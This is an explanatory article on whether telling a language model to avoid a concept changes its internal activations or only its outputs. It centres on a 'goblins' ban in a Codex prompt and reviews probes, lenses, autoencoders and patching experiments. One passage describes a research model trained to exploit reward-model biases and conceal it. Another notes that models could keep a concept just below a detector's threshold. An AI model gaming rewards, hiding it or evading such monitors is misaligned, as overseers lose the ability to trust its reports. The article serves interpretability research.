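# Does telling a language model to avoid a concept change its internal representations or only its outputs?

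## What is prompt-level suppression, and what could it change?

Prompt-level suppression means telling a language model in its prompt to avoid a concept. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but it usually keeps the concept out of the answers. Its effect inside the model is much less clear. The internal representation of the concept might weaken, or it might stay active without the concept appearing in the answers, and someone reading only the answers couldn't tell which.

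An odd example became public in April 2026. OpenAI had posted the code of Codex, its coding agent, on GitHub, and the instructions for GPT-5.5 included the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", with an exception for when the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to what the user asked. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the line on his blog on 28 April. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* pointed out that the line appears twice in the same document.

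### Why OpenAI banned goblins

OpenAI explained the habit a day later in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It dated back at least to GPT-5.1, after whose launch ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced the cause. ChatGPT users could then choose a personality for the model, and the "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The habit came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a scoring rule rewards some answers over others. The score meant to encourage nerdiness also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to rate answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

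The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the tic spread. As mentions of goblins became more common in training with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the tic, some of those answers become examples for later training, and the next model produces the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, and further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These six are the creatures named in the Codex prompt. Frogs also turned up, but most of those mentions were legitimate. The six creatures form a concept cluster, meaning a concept with its synonyms, instances and close associates. It makes sense to ban the whole cluster, since a ban on goblins alone would still allow gremlins.

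OpenAI used a prompt mostly because of timing. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and the company added the instruction. A prompt is an easy fix for a model that has already finished training, and it is also easy to undo. For users who want the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and then starts Codex with the same model.

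OpenAI's goblin post relies on word counts, reward comparisons and searches of training data. It includes no measurements of GPT-5.5's internals with and without the line, so the case illustrates the question but doesn't show whether the line changes the model's representations or only its outputs. OpenAI does have methods for studying internals. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, published five months earlier, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) searched a model's internals for the sources of misaligned answers.

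Outsiders could examine only the model's text. Arena, a site where people compare models, uses no such instruction and reported that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins freely there. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes small tests of five GPT models with and without the Codex prompt, ten runs each. When asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten without the prompt and never with it. GPT-5.5 never gave that answer in either condition, so there was nothing to suppress. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without the prompt and "good" all ten times with it. The ban doesn't obviously explain this change, and other parts of the Codex prompt could be responsible. At most, the test suggests that a prompt can change what a model writes about a concept as well as how often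 it mentions the concept.

### How a model gets from prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few terms cover most of how a transformer works. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an adjustment and adds it on, so that a running total travels up the stack at every token. This running total is the residual stream. If x is the vector that enters a layer at some token, the vector that leaves is

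x + a + m

where a is what attention contributes and m is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. Attention is the mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens. It gives the word "goblins" near the top of a long prompt a route to the five-hundredth word of the reply. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

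The model uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every user and every prompt. The weights store what the model knows about goblins (that they are small, that they live in caves, that "gremlin" has a similar meaning). The model computes the activations, which include the residual stream, afresh for each piece of text.

Methods for keeping a concept out of a model's answers differ in which of these numbers they change. Prompting directly changes only the input text, which in turn changes the activations but not the weights.

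Activation steering directly changes a model's activations as it runs. An engineer adds a direction representing the concept to the residual stream or removes that direction from it. When the engineer stops, the model behaves as it did before.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove a piece of knowledge or an ability from a trained model by changing its weights. It is difficult to do this without damaging the model's other abilities.

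Fine-tuning changes the weights too, through further training on chosen examples or rewards. It is usually meant to change behaviour, and the knowledge behind the old behaviour may survive. Fine-tuning can also train a habit that began in a prompt into the weights. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) built a training set for one such habit by having a small model answer 10,000 user messages under a prompt that borrows the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and adds an instruction to include a goblin every time. The answers that followed the instruction became the fine-tuning examples.

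### What would count as changing a representation?

Much of the disagreement about prompts comes from the word "representation", which can refer to three things. The first is knowledge stored in the model's weights. The second is the concept's temporary presence in the activations while the model writes its answer. The third is activation that would change the answer if it were removed.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot erase or rewrite the knowledge stored in them. The Codex instruction even depends on that knowledge, because without it a model could hardly identify when goblins are relevant or classify a hobgoblin under "other creatures".

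A concept can be active inside a model without affecting its output. Suppose GPT-5.5 describes a bug in someone's code without naming any creature. The goblin concept may have been inactive throughout. It may have been active only because the model had read the ban, with no effect on the description. It may have shaped the wording anyway, so that the bug became a "mischievous little troublemaker". Or it may have helped keep the word out, if the model uses the concept to recognise "goblin" and lower its probability. In all four cases, the model would appear to obey the ban. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests whether a banned concept remains recoverable from a model's activations while the model complies. Testing whether that activity affects the output takes a different kind of experiment.

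A prompt that changes a model's next-token probabilities must also change some of its activations, because the weights are fixed and the probabilities are computed from the activations. The claim that a prompt changes "only the outputs" therefore can't be literally true. A narrower, more sensible version is that the concept stays just as active through most of the computation, and the change comes late, near the choice of words.

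The opposite claim, that a prompt does change the model's activations, is true and nearly empty, because any change to a prompt does so. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a strong form of this. Write r(s) for the final vector at the last token of a prompt s. For a standard transformer that starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, the usual method of training, the theorem holds with probability one:

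if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′)

The proof uses the squared distance between the two vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights will not land on it. It can't be zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always gives the two prompts different vectors. The proof also shows that gradient descent never moves the weights into the thin set. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that gave the same vector. The guarantee can fail under some conditions, such as coarse rounding of the model's numbers.

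So adding a comma to the Codex prompt changes the activations, and so does swapping "goblins" for "gargoyles". The theorem doesn't establish how large the change is or whether it matters. The same work includes an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text of a prompt from the activations for every token at a single layer. A prompt that bans goblins has to name or describe them, so the activations will contain some trace of goblins. Finding that trace in a suppression experiment may show little more than that the model processed its instructions.

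A useful experiment therefore has to determine which activations change, where, and with what effect. It needs to compare the ban with another prompt for the same task, such as one that never mentions goblins (a no-mention baseline) or one that mentions them without forbidding them. It should distinguish activity at the tokens of the ban from activity at the tokens of the answer, and activity in early layers from activity in late ones. Researchers also have to alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

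### The white bear

The suspicion that a ban might make matters worse comes from psychology. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) reported an experiment in which 34 students sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder. Half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they failed, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in reverse order. While trying to avoid the thought, the students reported it more than once a minute on average. Those who had suppressed it first then reported it about 22 times in the five minutes when they were supposed to think of it, compared with about 16 times for those who had started with that task.

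A second experiment repeated the effect, with 34 reports against 15, and added a group told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. That group reported 21 in the later period, a much smaller rebound, although thinking of the car did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression. Wegner and colleagues took this as support for their explanation that people looking for distractions connect the unwanted thought to everything else they think about, so the room later reminds them of it. In the better-known account, summarised in Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory*, one mental process looks for distractions while another checks for the forbidden thought, and the checking brings the thought to mind. Psychologists call the general finding ironic rebound. It is not universal, since thoughts about white bears declined over the session in a later variant, *Suppression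 of Negative and Neutral Thoughts*.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) draws the parallel with language models. It proposes that a model following an instruction not to mention something activates an internal representation of that thing, which could then make the forbidden word more likely. One of the forum tests produced a result a little like this. When asked for a creature beginning with "G", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the Codex prompt and did so three times in ten with it. But the question also told the model to ignore its system prompt, and three out of ten is weak evidence.

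The human result also carries over less directly than the shared white bear example suggests. Wegner's students were trying not to think of a white bear, but the Codex prompt forbids only talking about goblins, so a model that represented goblins internally without mentioning them would fully comply. The rebound appeared once the students were free to think of the bear again, while the Codex instruction applies as long as it remains in the prompt. A model might therefore show intrusions during a ban and no rebound after it, or the reverse. The psychologists learned of a thought only when a student spoke or rang the bell, so they could not separate having the thought from reporting it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can record its internal representations and its outputs separately.

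## How can anyone see whether a concept is active inside a model?

A concept such as "goblin" is usually spread over many of the numbers in an activation vector, and each number contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole vector, using several methods. Most of these detect a concept's temporary presence in the activations, while activation patching tests whether that presence affects the answer. None of them measures the knowledge stored in the weights.

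### Directions and probes

The simplest instrument is a concept vector. To find one for bread, a researcher runs the model on a prompt about bread, records the residual stream at one token, and subtracts the average of the same recording for many unrelated words. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, an August 2026 benchmark of 25 models with public weights, uses the prompt "Tell me about bread" and 99 other words:

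v = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Here h is the vector at the last token of the prompt. The subtraction removes what all the "Tell me about" prompts have in common, and the remainder should be particular to bread. To look for bread in a new activation h, the researcher compares its direction with v, often by cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a value as small as 0.1 may be a strong signal. But real activations aren't random, and unrelated texts can share a direction, so the raw cosine means little by itself. The benchmark multiplies the cosine by the length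 of h, then expresses the difference between two conditions in units of the model's ordinary variation.

A concept vector made from prompts about bread responds to anything that separates those prompts from the others, which could include kitchens and breakfast. Some of this overlap is useful when the target is a group of related concepts, since a goblin vector should also respond to gremlins. But the overlap makes a weak signal hard to interpret.

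A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. The researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept, then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. Because the fitting can tune out irrelevant variation, a probe is often more sensitive than a simple difference of averages. It can also latch on to an accident of the examples, so it needs testing on a different kind of text. And it covers only the concept someone chose in advance. Probes are the instrument behind the white bear study of banned concepts mentioned earlier.

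A probe result of "absent" means only that the concept's measured strength was below a threshold. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* set its thresholds so that only 1% of trials without any instruction triggered a detection. It also found that most of the models could raise and lower a concept's strength on request, so a model could in principle keep a concept just below the threshold.

### Reading a middle layer as words

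The logit lens needs no examples. It takes the model's last steps, which normally turn the final vector into next-token probabilities, and applies them to a vector h from a middle layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling, the matrix W_U (the unembedding) gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", the middle layers favoured "million" before the model settled on a comma. The trick works because the residual stream is a running total, so the middle layers tend to keep roughly the same coordinates as the last one.

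In an example from the same post, GPT-2 read a passage that was about to repeat the phrase "when people say plasma", and it correctly predicted "plasma". The lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers, even though the model must have kept some record of it in order to copy it. The lens could miss a forbidden word in the same way.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models. The tuned lens instead learns a translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This makes it better at predicting the output but poorly suited to finding unspoken concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the lenses on a question that required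 Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of Mars before answering "red". The tuned lens favoured "red" from less than halfway up the network and mostly missed Mars. For the same reason, it will tend to miss "goblin" when a ban keeps the word out of the output, even if the concept is active inside the model.

Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Suppose someone nudges the vector h at one token by a small amount. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vectors at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these shifts: it gives the change in each number of the final vector per unit of change in each number of h. The researchers computed it on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged over passages and positions, which gives one matrix J per layer:

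J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over all positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The second line uses J in place of the rest of the network and then applies the usual unembedding. If J leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single passage mostly reflects what the model is about to do in that passage. The average picks out the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called its J-lens vector.

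*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to a small Google model with 34 layers, given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" among the top words only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24.

In a harder test, Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the scoring systems used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. Even on ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe, they found "reward" and "bias" with the J-lens but not with the logit lens.

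The J-lens produces mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and nobody knows whether those layers hold no nameable concepts or the lens fails to read them. It also has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and a creature with a rare name could show up as similarly unhelpful fragments. A study of a banned cluster should therefore look for several of its members.

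### Features and descriptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into parts without a list of words. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a long dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d f + c

The first line turns h into a long list of feature strengths f, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero. The second adds up the directions for the active features, weighted by their strengths, to make ĥ, an approximation of h. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping most of f at zero. People or other models work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. One feature that Gurnee and colleagues describe responds to "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1", so it apparently represents limits on numbers.

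This suits ideas that have no one-word name, but finding no active feature is weak evidence that the concept is gone, because the dictionary may have no entry for it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to examine a model with the same kind of hidden objective. They found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits, which was exploiting the scoring system.

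Their own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), describes an activation in sentences. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the activation h into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original and the reconstruction, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

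FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions can reveal something that nobody thought to look for, and they have some connection to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was going to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model. About half the time, the couplet changed accordingly.

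NLA descriptions are often false, because training rewards text that helps with reconstruction whether or not it is true. According to figures quoted in *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the theme of a text were correct, but only 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details were. The post also describes an NLA for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and this NLA's training began with deliberately false descriptions. It still reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although an AI judge gave its claims an average accuracy of only 0.7%, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

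So a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the description is true. If a verbalizer mentions goblins once during an answer where they are banned, it may have made that up. Mentions at several neighbouring tokens deserve more weight, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that repeated claims were more often true. However, they could check only claims about the text the model had read, and there is no comparable record for checking claims about what it was thinking.

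### Changing an activation to see what it does

Activation patching tests causes. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, A and B, saves the activations from B, and copies one of them into the same place in run A:

h_A(layer, token) ← h_B(layer, token)

The model then finishes run A as usual. If its answer moves towards the answer from run B, the copied vector contained something that affects the answer. For a goblin ban, prompt A could include the ban and prompt B could give the same task without it. If copying a vector from B made the model mention goblins again, the ban would be acting through that layer and token.

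A whole vector carries much more than one concept, so a change in output after a patch might come from something else that differs between the runs. A patch with no effect doesn't show that the concept is inactive, because another layer or token may hold the same information.

Gurnee and colleagues use a narrower version that swaps only two concepts. They measure how much of the activation lies along the J-lens vectors for two words, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. When they ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8. When they swap "spider" for "ant", it answers 6, although the question names neither animal. This is good evidence that the model was using the spider representation to answer.

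In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. The failures were concentrated among concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap, so a failed swap may mean that the researchers chose the wrong direction rather than that the model doesn't use the concept.

### More active than what, and where?

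Calling a concept "active" implies a comparison with another run, and the choice of run can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a goblin probe averages 0.1 when the prompt never mentions goblins, 0.6 when it mentions them in passing, and 0.4 when it bans them. The ban quadruples the probe's average relative to no mention but lowers it by a third relative to a passing mention.

Comparing a ban with a prompt that never mentions the concept gives the total effect of adding the ban, which matters to a company deciding whether to put the line in its prompt. Comparing it with a prompt that only mentions the concept isolates the effect of forbidding, since both prompts contain the word. This control is important because Gurnee and colleagues found that naming a concept was enough to bring it into the J-lens on most trials of some tasks. A ban on something unrelated, such as violins, would show how much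 of the change comes from having any ban at all. For example, a model under a restriction might write more stiffly, which could shift the probe's score. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* compares "don't think about bread" with no instruction, so its suppression score combines the effects of naming bread and forbidding it.

The tokens matter as much as the comparison, because the words of the ban leave their own trace of goblins. Suppose a prompt and its answer have five tokens each, and the concept scores 1 on every prompt token and 0 on every answer token. The average over all ten is

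(5 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 0.5

If a concept scores 1 on every token of a prompt and 0 on every token of an equally long answer, averaging over both gives 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the concept persisted at half strength. Separate averages for the prompt and the answer show that it disappeared when the answer began. Taking the highest score across both is even more misleading, since it gives 1. Averages and peaks can also differ within an answer, where a concept that scores 1 on a single token out of a hundred and 0 on the rest has a peak of 1 and an average of 0.01. *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* avoids mixing prompt and answer by giving its detectors only the activations from the sentence that the model writes.

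Even if a concept scores 0 on the answer tokens, the prompt tokens can still matter, because attention lets the model draw on them at any later point. Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the tokens of a user's message that asked whether the model detected an inserted thought. The model named lightning only when it had to identify the thought in its reply. Similarly, a representation of goblins at the tokens of a ban might matter only when the model is about to write "goblin".

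### Decodable is not the same as used

Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage without naming the language, and swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The word "Spanish" had been equally visible in the J-lens during both tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages.

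The model must have used information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it didn't depend on the representation that the lens displayed. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't display. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines in about the right place, though no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping the numbers' vectors had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the numbers appeared and swapping their vectors changed the answer. So whether a representation appears in the lens doesn't establish whether the model is using it.

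The same work measured how much of a concept vector matters when a model names the concept. The test uses the J-space, the set of activations that can be made by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The researchers made concept vectors from "Tell me about" prompts, much like the benchmark's, and split each one into a J-space part, which was the best approximation from 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, or squared length.

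They then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item from the same category, changing either the J-space part of the concept vectors or the remainder, with the changes scaled to equal size. A swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five likeliest outputs. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for complete J-lens vectors. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from reactivating the concept in the J-space at later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

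This is a problem for studies that rely on concept vectors. Suppose an activation contains the whole goblin vector, scaled to give a score of 1. If a ban removed only the J-space part, the score would still be about 0.93, so a researcher would report almost no change even though the model had lost most of what it needs to name the concept. If the ban removed only the remainder, the score would fall to about 0.07, but the model could probably still say "goblin" easily.

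Some of the J-space's advantage is built in, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. The gap was narrower in a test of 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity fixed. But neither test involved a forbidden concept, and a model might use different directions to avoid a word than to say it.

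### "Avoid bread" and "the topic is bread"

In the discussion of *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a reader argued that a model plausibly has to keep some representation such as AVOID(bread) to follow the instruction "Don't think about bread". This could lie in a very different direction from TOPIC(bread), the representation the model forms when bread is the subject. The benchmark builds its bread vector from prompts that ask about bread, so it might detect the loss of TOPIC(bread) but miss AVOID(bread).

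If the two directions are at right angles, an activation that contains a large amount of AVOID(bread) and no TOPIC(bread) scores exactly 0 on the bread vector. A weak bread signal would then mean only that the model wasn't treating bread as its topic, not that it had no representation of bread.

The benchmark's developers replied that this was possible, but that keeping such a representation was "within the spirit" of what they wanted to measure. They said telling the cases apart would probably take more detailed tasks or "some algebra of thoughts". The reader answered that the results then fitted a weaker claim, that different prompts produce different representations of the task, and that calling this control over activations was a stretch. The developers said they didn't quite see the difference, since they considered it a form of control that models respond differently when told to think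 about something and when told not to.

The developers' argument about what counts as "control" is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a low score shows that a concept is absent when a prompt tells the model to avoid it. Using several detectors helps only if at least one can recognise the form the concept takes under that instruction, and a probe trained on ordinary texts about bread may not. A more direct test would train a probe to tell a ban on bread from a ban on violins, using only the answer tokens, and then try it on bans with new wording. If the probe succeeded, the model would still contain information about which concept to avoid. Removing the probe's direction while the model wrote would then show whether the model needed that information to comply.

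## What happens inside when a model is told not to think about something?

When a model avoids a banned word, its text changes along with its activations, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the activations comes from the ban or from the different text. Several research groups have solved this by keeping the text the same. They ask a model to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept. If the model copies correctly, it writes the same words under both instructions, so any difference in its activations at those words comes from the instruction. These experiments measure the concept's temporary presence in the activations, not the knowledge stored in the weights. They also don't remove the concept's activity to test whether it affects anything.

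### Aquariums

Lindsey (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, ran the experiment on nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt gave the model a sentence to write, added either "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence" or "Don't think about aquariums while you write the sentence", and told it to write nothing else. Lindsey used 50 everyday sentences, such as "Snowflakes drifted lazily from the gray sky", and 50 concept words. He made a concept vector for each word from a "Tell me about" prompt, then measured the cosine similarity between that vector and the residual stream at every token of the copied sentence.

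In Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two-thirds of the way up, the aquariums vector was strongly active under "think", particularly at certain tokens. It was weaker under "don't think" but still slightly above zero. In all the Claude models, whatever their general ability, the concept was more active under "think" than under "don't think", and in most of them it stayed above baseline even when they were told not to think about it.

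Incentives produced results very similar to those of explicit orders. Lindsey tried "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", and the same sentence with "punished". Other pairs said that the user would be happy or sad, or would donate to charity or to terrorist organisations. The gap between the positive and negative versions shrank or disappeared when the prompt merely put the word in an affirmative or negative statement, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". So the models distinguished between prompts that gave them a reason to think about aquariums and prompts that gave them a reason not to, rather than simply reacting to a "not" near the word.

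However, both main prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the gap between them doesn't show whether "think" raises the concept's activity or "don't think" lowers it. Some later replications tested this by adding a baseline prompt that didn't mention the concept.

Lindsey also found that models differed in the last layers. In some, including Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept's activity fell back to baseline by the final layer even when the model was told to think about the concept, so it had effectively no influence on the next word. In others, it stayed above baseline through the final layer. One possible reason is that more capable models are more confident about the next word, and the representation of that word masks everything else.

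### How an instruction could change the activity

The word "aquariums" appears only in the prompt, so some mechanism has to carry information about it to the tokens of the copied sentence. Lindsey's proposed explanation starts with attention heads, the units within a layer that collect information from earlier tokens. Some heads probably read weakly from most of the earlier text, so they would carry a little information about every word in the prompt to every later position. An instruction could then adjust how much they carry about a particular word.

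The standard formula for attention shows how. At each token, a head computes a query q. Each earlier token j has a key k_j, and the weight the head gives to that token is

s_j = (q · k_j) / √d

weight_j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n))

where d is the length of the key. Lindsey suggests that the model works out how worthy of attention a word or sentence is and stores the result in the keys, as a kind of tag that attracts attention or repels it. Suppose a head gives "aquariums" a weight of 1%. A tag that raises the word's score by 2 lifts the weight to about 7%, and a tag that lowers the score by 2 cuts it to about 0.14%. The weight never reaches exactly zero, so a ban that worked only in this way would leave a faint trace of the concept.

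This explanation fits the finding that rewards and punishments work about as well as orders, since a model could use one tagging circuit for all of them. Lindsey suspects that such a circuit developed to handle requests to talk about a topic, and that the model also uses it when told to "think about" one. But the explanation is speculative, and testing it would require finding the heads involved and changing the tags.

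### "Ignore" works better than "don't think"

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the J-lens, which shows the words an activation makes a model more likely to say. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. "Lemon" sometimes appeared, as did words for the mental activity, such as "imagine" and "thinking". In the last few layers, the lens instead showed the next piece of "crookedly". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

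The researchers then counted how often the target became the top word at any layer and any token of the copied text. With no instruction, this almost never happened. Under "think about" instructions, it happened in a substantial share of trials, generally more often in larger models. Under instructions to ignore the concept, it still happened, but much less often than under "think about".

An appendix compares different types of instruction, using five to eight wordings of each. The "ignore" prompts include statements such as "X is irrelevant to this task". The appendix adds prompts that mention the concept without an instruction and prompts that forbid thinking about it, such as "whatever you do, do not think about X". Mentioning a concept put it at the top of the lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it increased that rate only modestly. Forbidding the thought left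 the rate about where a mention put it. The "ignore" prompts brought it well below that level in every model tested.

Gurnee and colleagues call the result for outright bans a "white bear" effect. In the usual account of that effect, known as ironic rebound, trying to suppress a thought helps bring it to mind. Here the ban doesn't cancel the effect of mentioning the concept, but it doesn't seem to add to it either. This looks more like priming, in which a word makes related ideas more active, than like ironic rebound.

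The "ignore" result also shows that naming a concept doesn't guarantee that an attempt to keep it out will fail. "X is irrelevant to this task" names X just as a ban does, yet the concept surfaces less often. One possible reason is that ordinary text contains many remarks about what does and doesn't matter, which a model has to use to predict what comes next, whereas text in which someone is ordered not to think of a thing often goes on to discuss it. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the experiment doesn't show that "goblins are irrelevant" would keep goblins out of an answer better than "never talk about goblins."

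Wording also mattered when the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a text. Some prompts asked directly for a count, and others asked the model to "figure out the column number". In Claude Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers in the lens that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56%, depending on the wording. A result from one phrasing may therefore not hold for another.

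### "Damn"

In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues used 40 concepts (30 famous names and 10 common nouns) to compare a finished Claude model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Both models copied every sentence perfectly. In nearly every trial, the concept was among the top five words in the lens at some token, whether the prompt told the model to think about the concept or not to think about it. For example, when the finished model was told not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, "bridge" appeared in the lens.

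Across the 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five in 93% of the finished model's trials under the ban, and "damn" did so in 82%. In the base model, the figures were 17% for the "fail" words and 30% for "damn". Neither appeared in either model when the prompt told it to think about the concept.

The researchers tentatively suggest that the words are a trace of the finished model assessing its own thinking. But they caution that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed about it. The instruction alone might produce the words, because "don't think about the Golden Gate Bridge" is a well-known kind of impossible request, and a model trained on human conversation could associate it with failing.

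Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing trials where suppression failed with trials where it succeeded. If "damn" appeared equally often in both, the instruction would be the more likely cause. The 40-concept test can't be used for this comparison because suppression almost never succeeded in it. They could also remove the concept's J-lens direction while leaving the ban in the prompt, and check whether "damn" disappeared.

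The concept stays active in both models despite the instruction to avoid it, so assistant training isn't what makes it persist. That training does seem to change what else becomes active alongside the concept.

### Open models

Two replications from the summer of 2026 ran Lindsey's prompts on models with public weights. One researcher used Google's Gemma 3 27B and added a condition missing from the original, a prompt that asks for the sentence without mentioning the concept. Pairing the 50 words with the 50 sentences gave 2,500 trials for each instruction. Gemma was supposed to copy the sentence exactly, but it changed the text in 712 of the "think" trials, usually by working the concept in, compared with 4 of the "don't think" trials. The researcher excluded all of these, which probably removed some of the cases in which the concept was most active.

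In the remaining trials, "think" raised the concept's activity in the second half of the network above its level when the prompt never mentioned the concept. "Don't think" also raised it, but by at most a tenth as much.

The researcher also decoded the activations with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a short description. For a token copied while Gemma was supposed to think about blood, the description mentioned "a crimson stain". For the same token under "don't think", it described a sentence-completion exercise. GPT-4.1 then scored how clearly each description referred to the concept, from 0 to 100, for 8 concepts and 16 sentences:

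| Prompt | Average score per token | Average of each sentence's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the concept | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the concept | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention of the concept | 0.04 | 0.2 |

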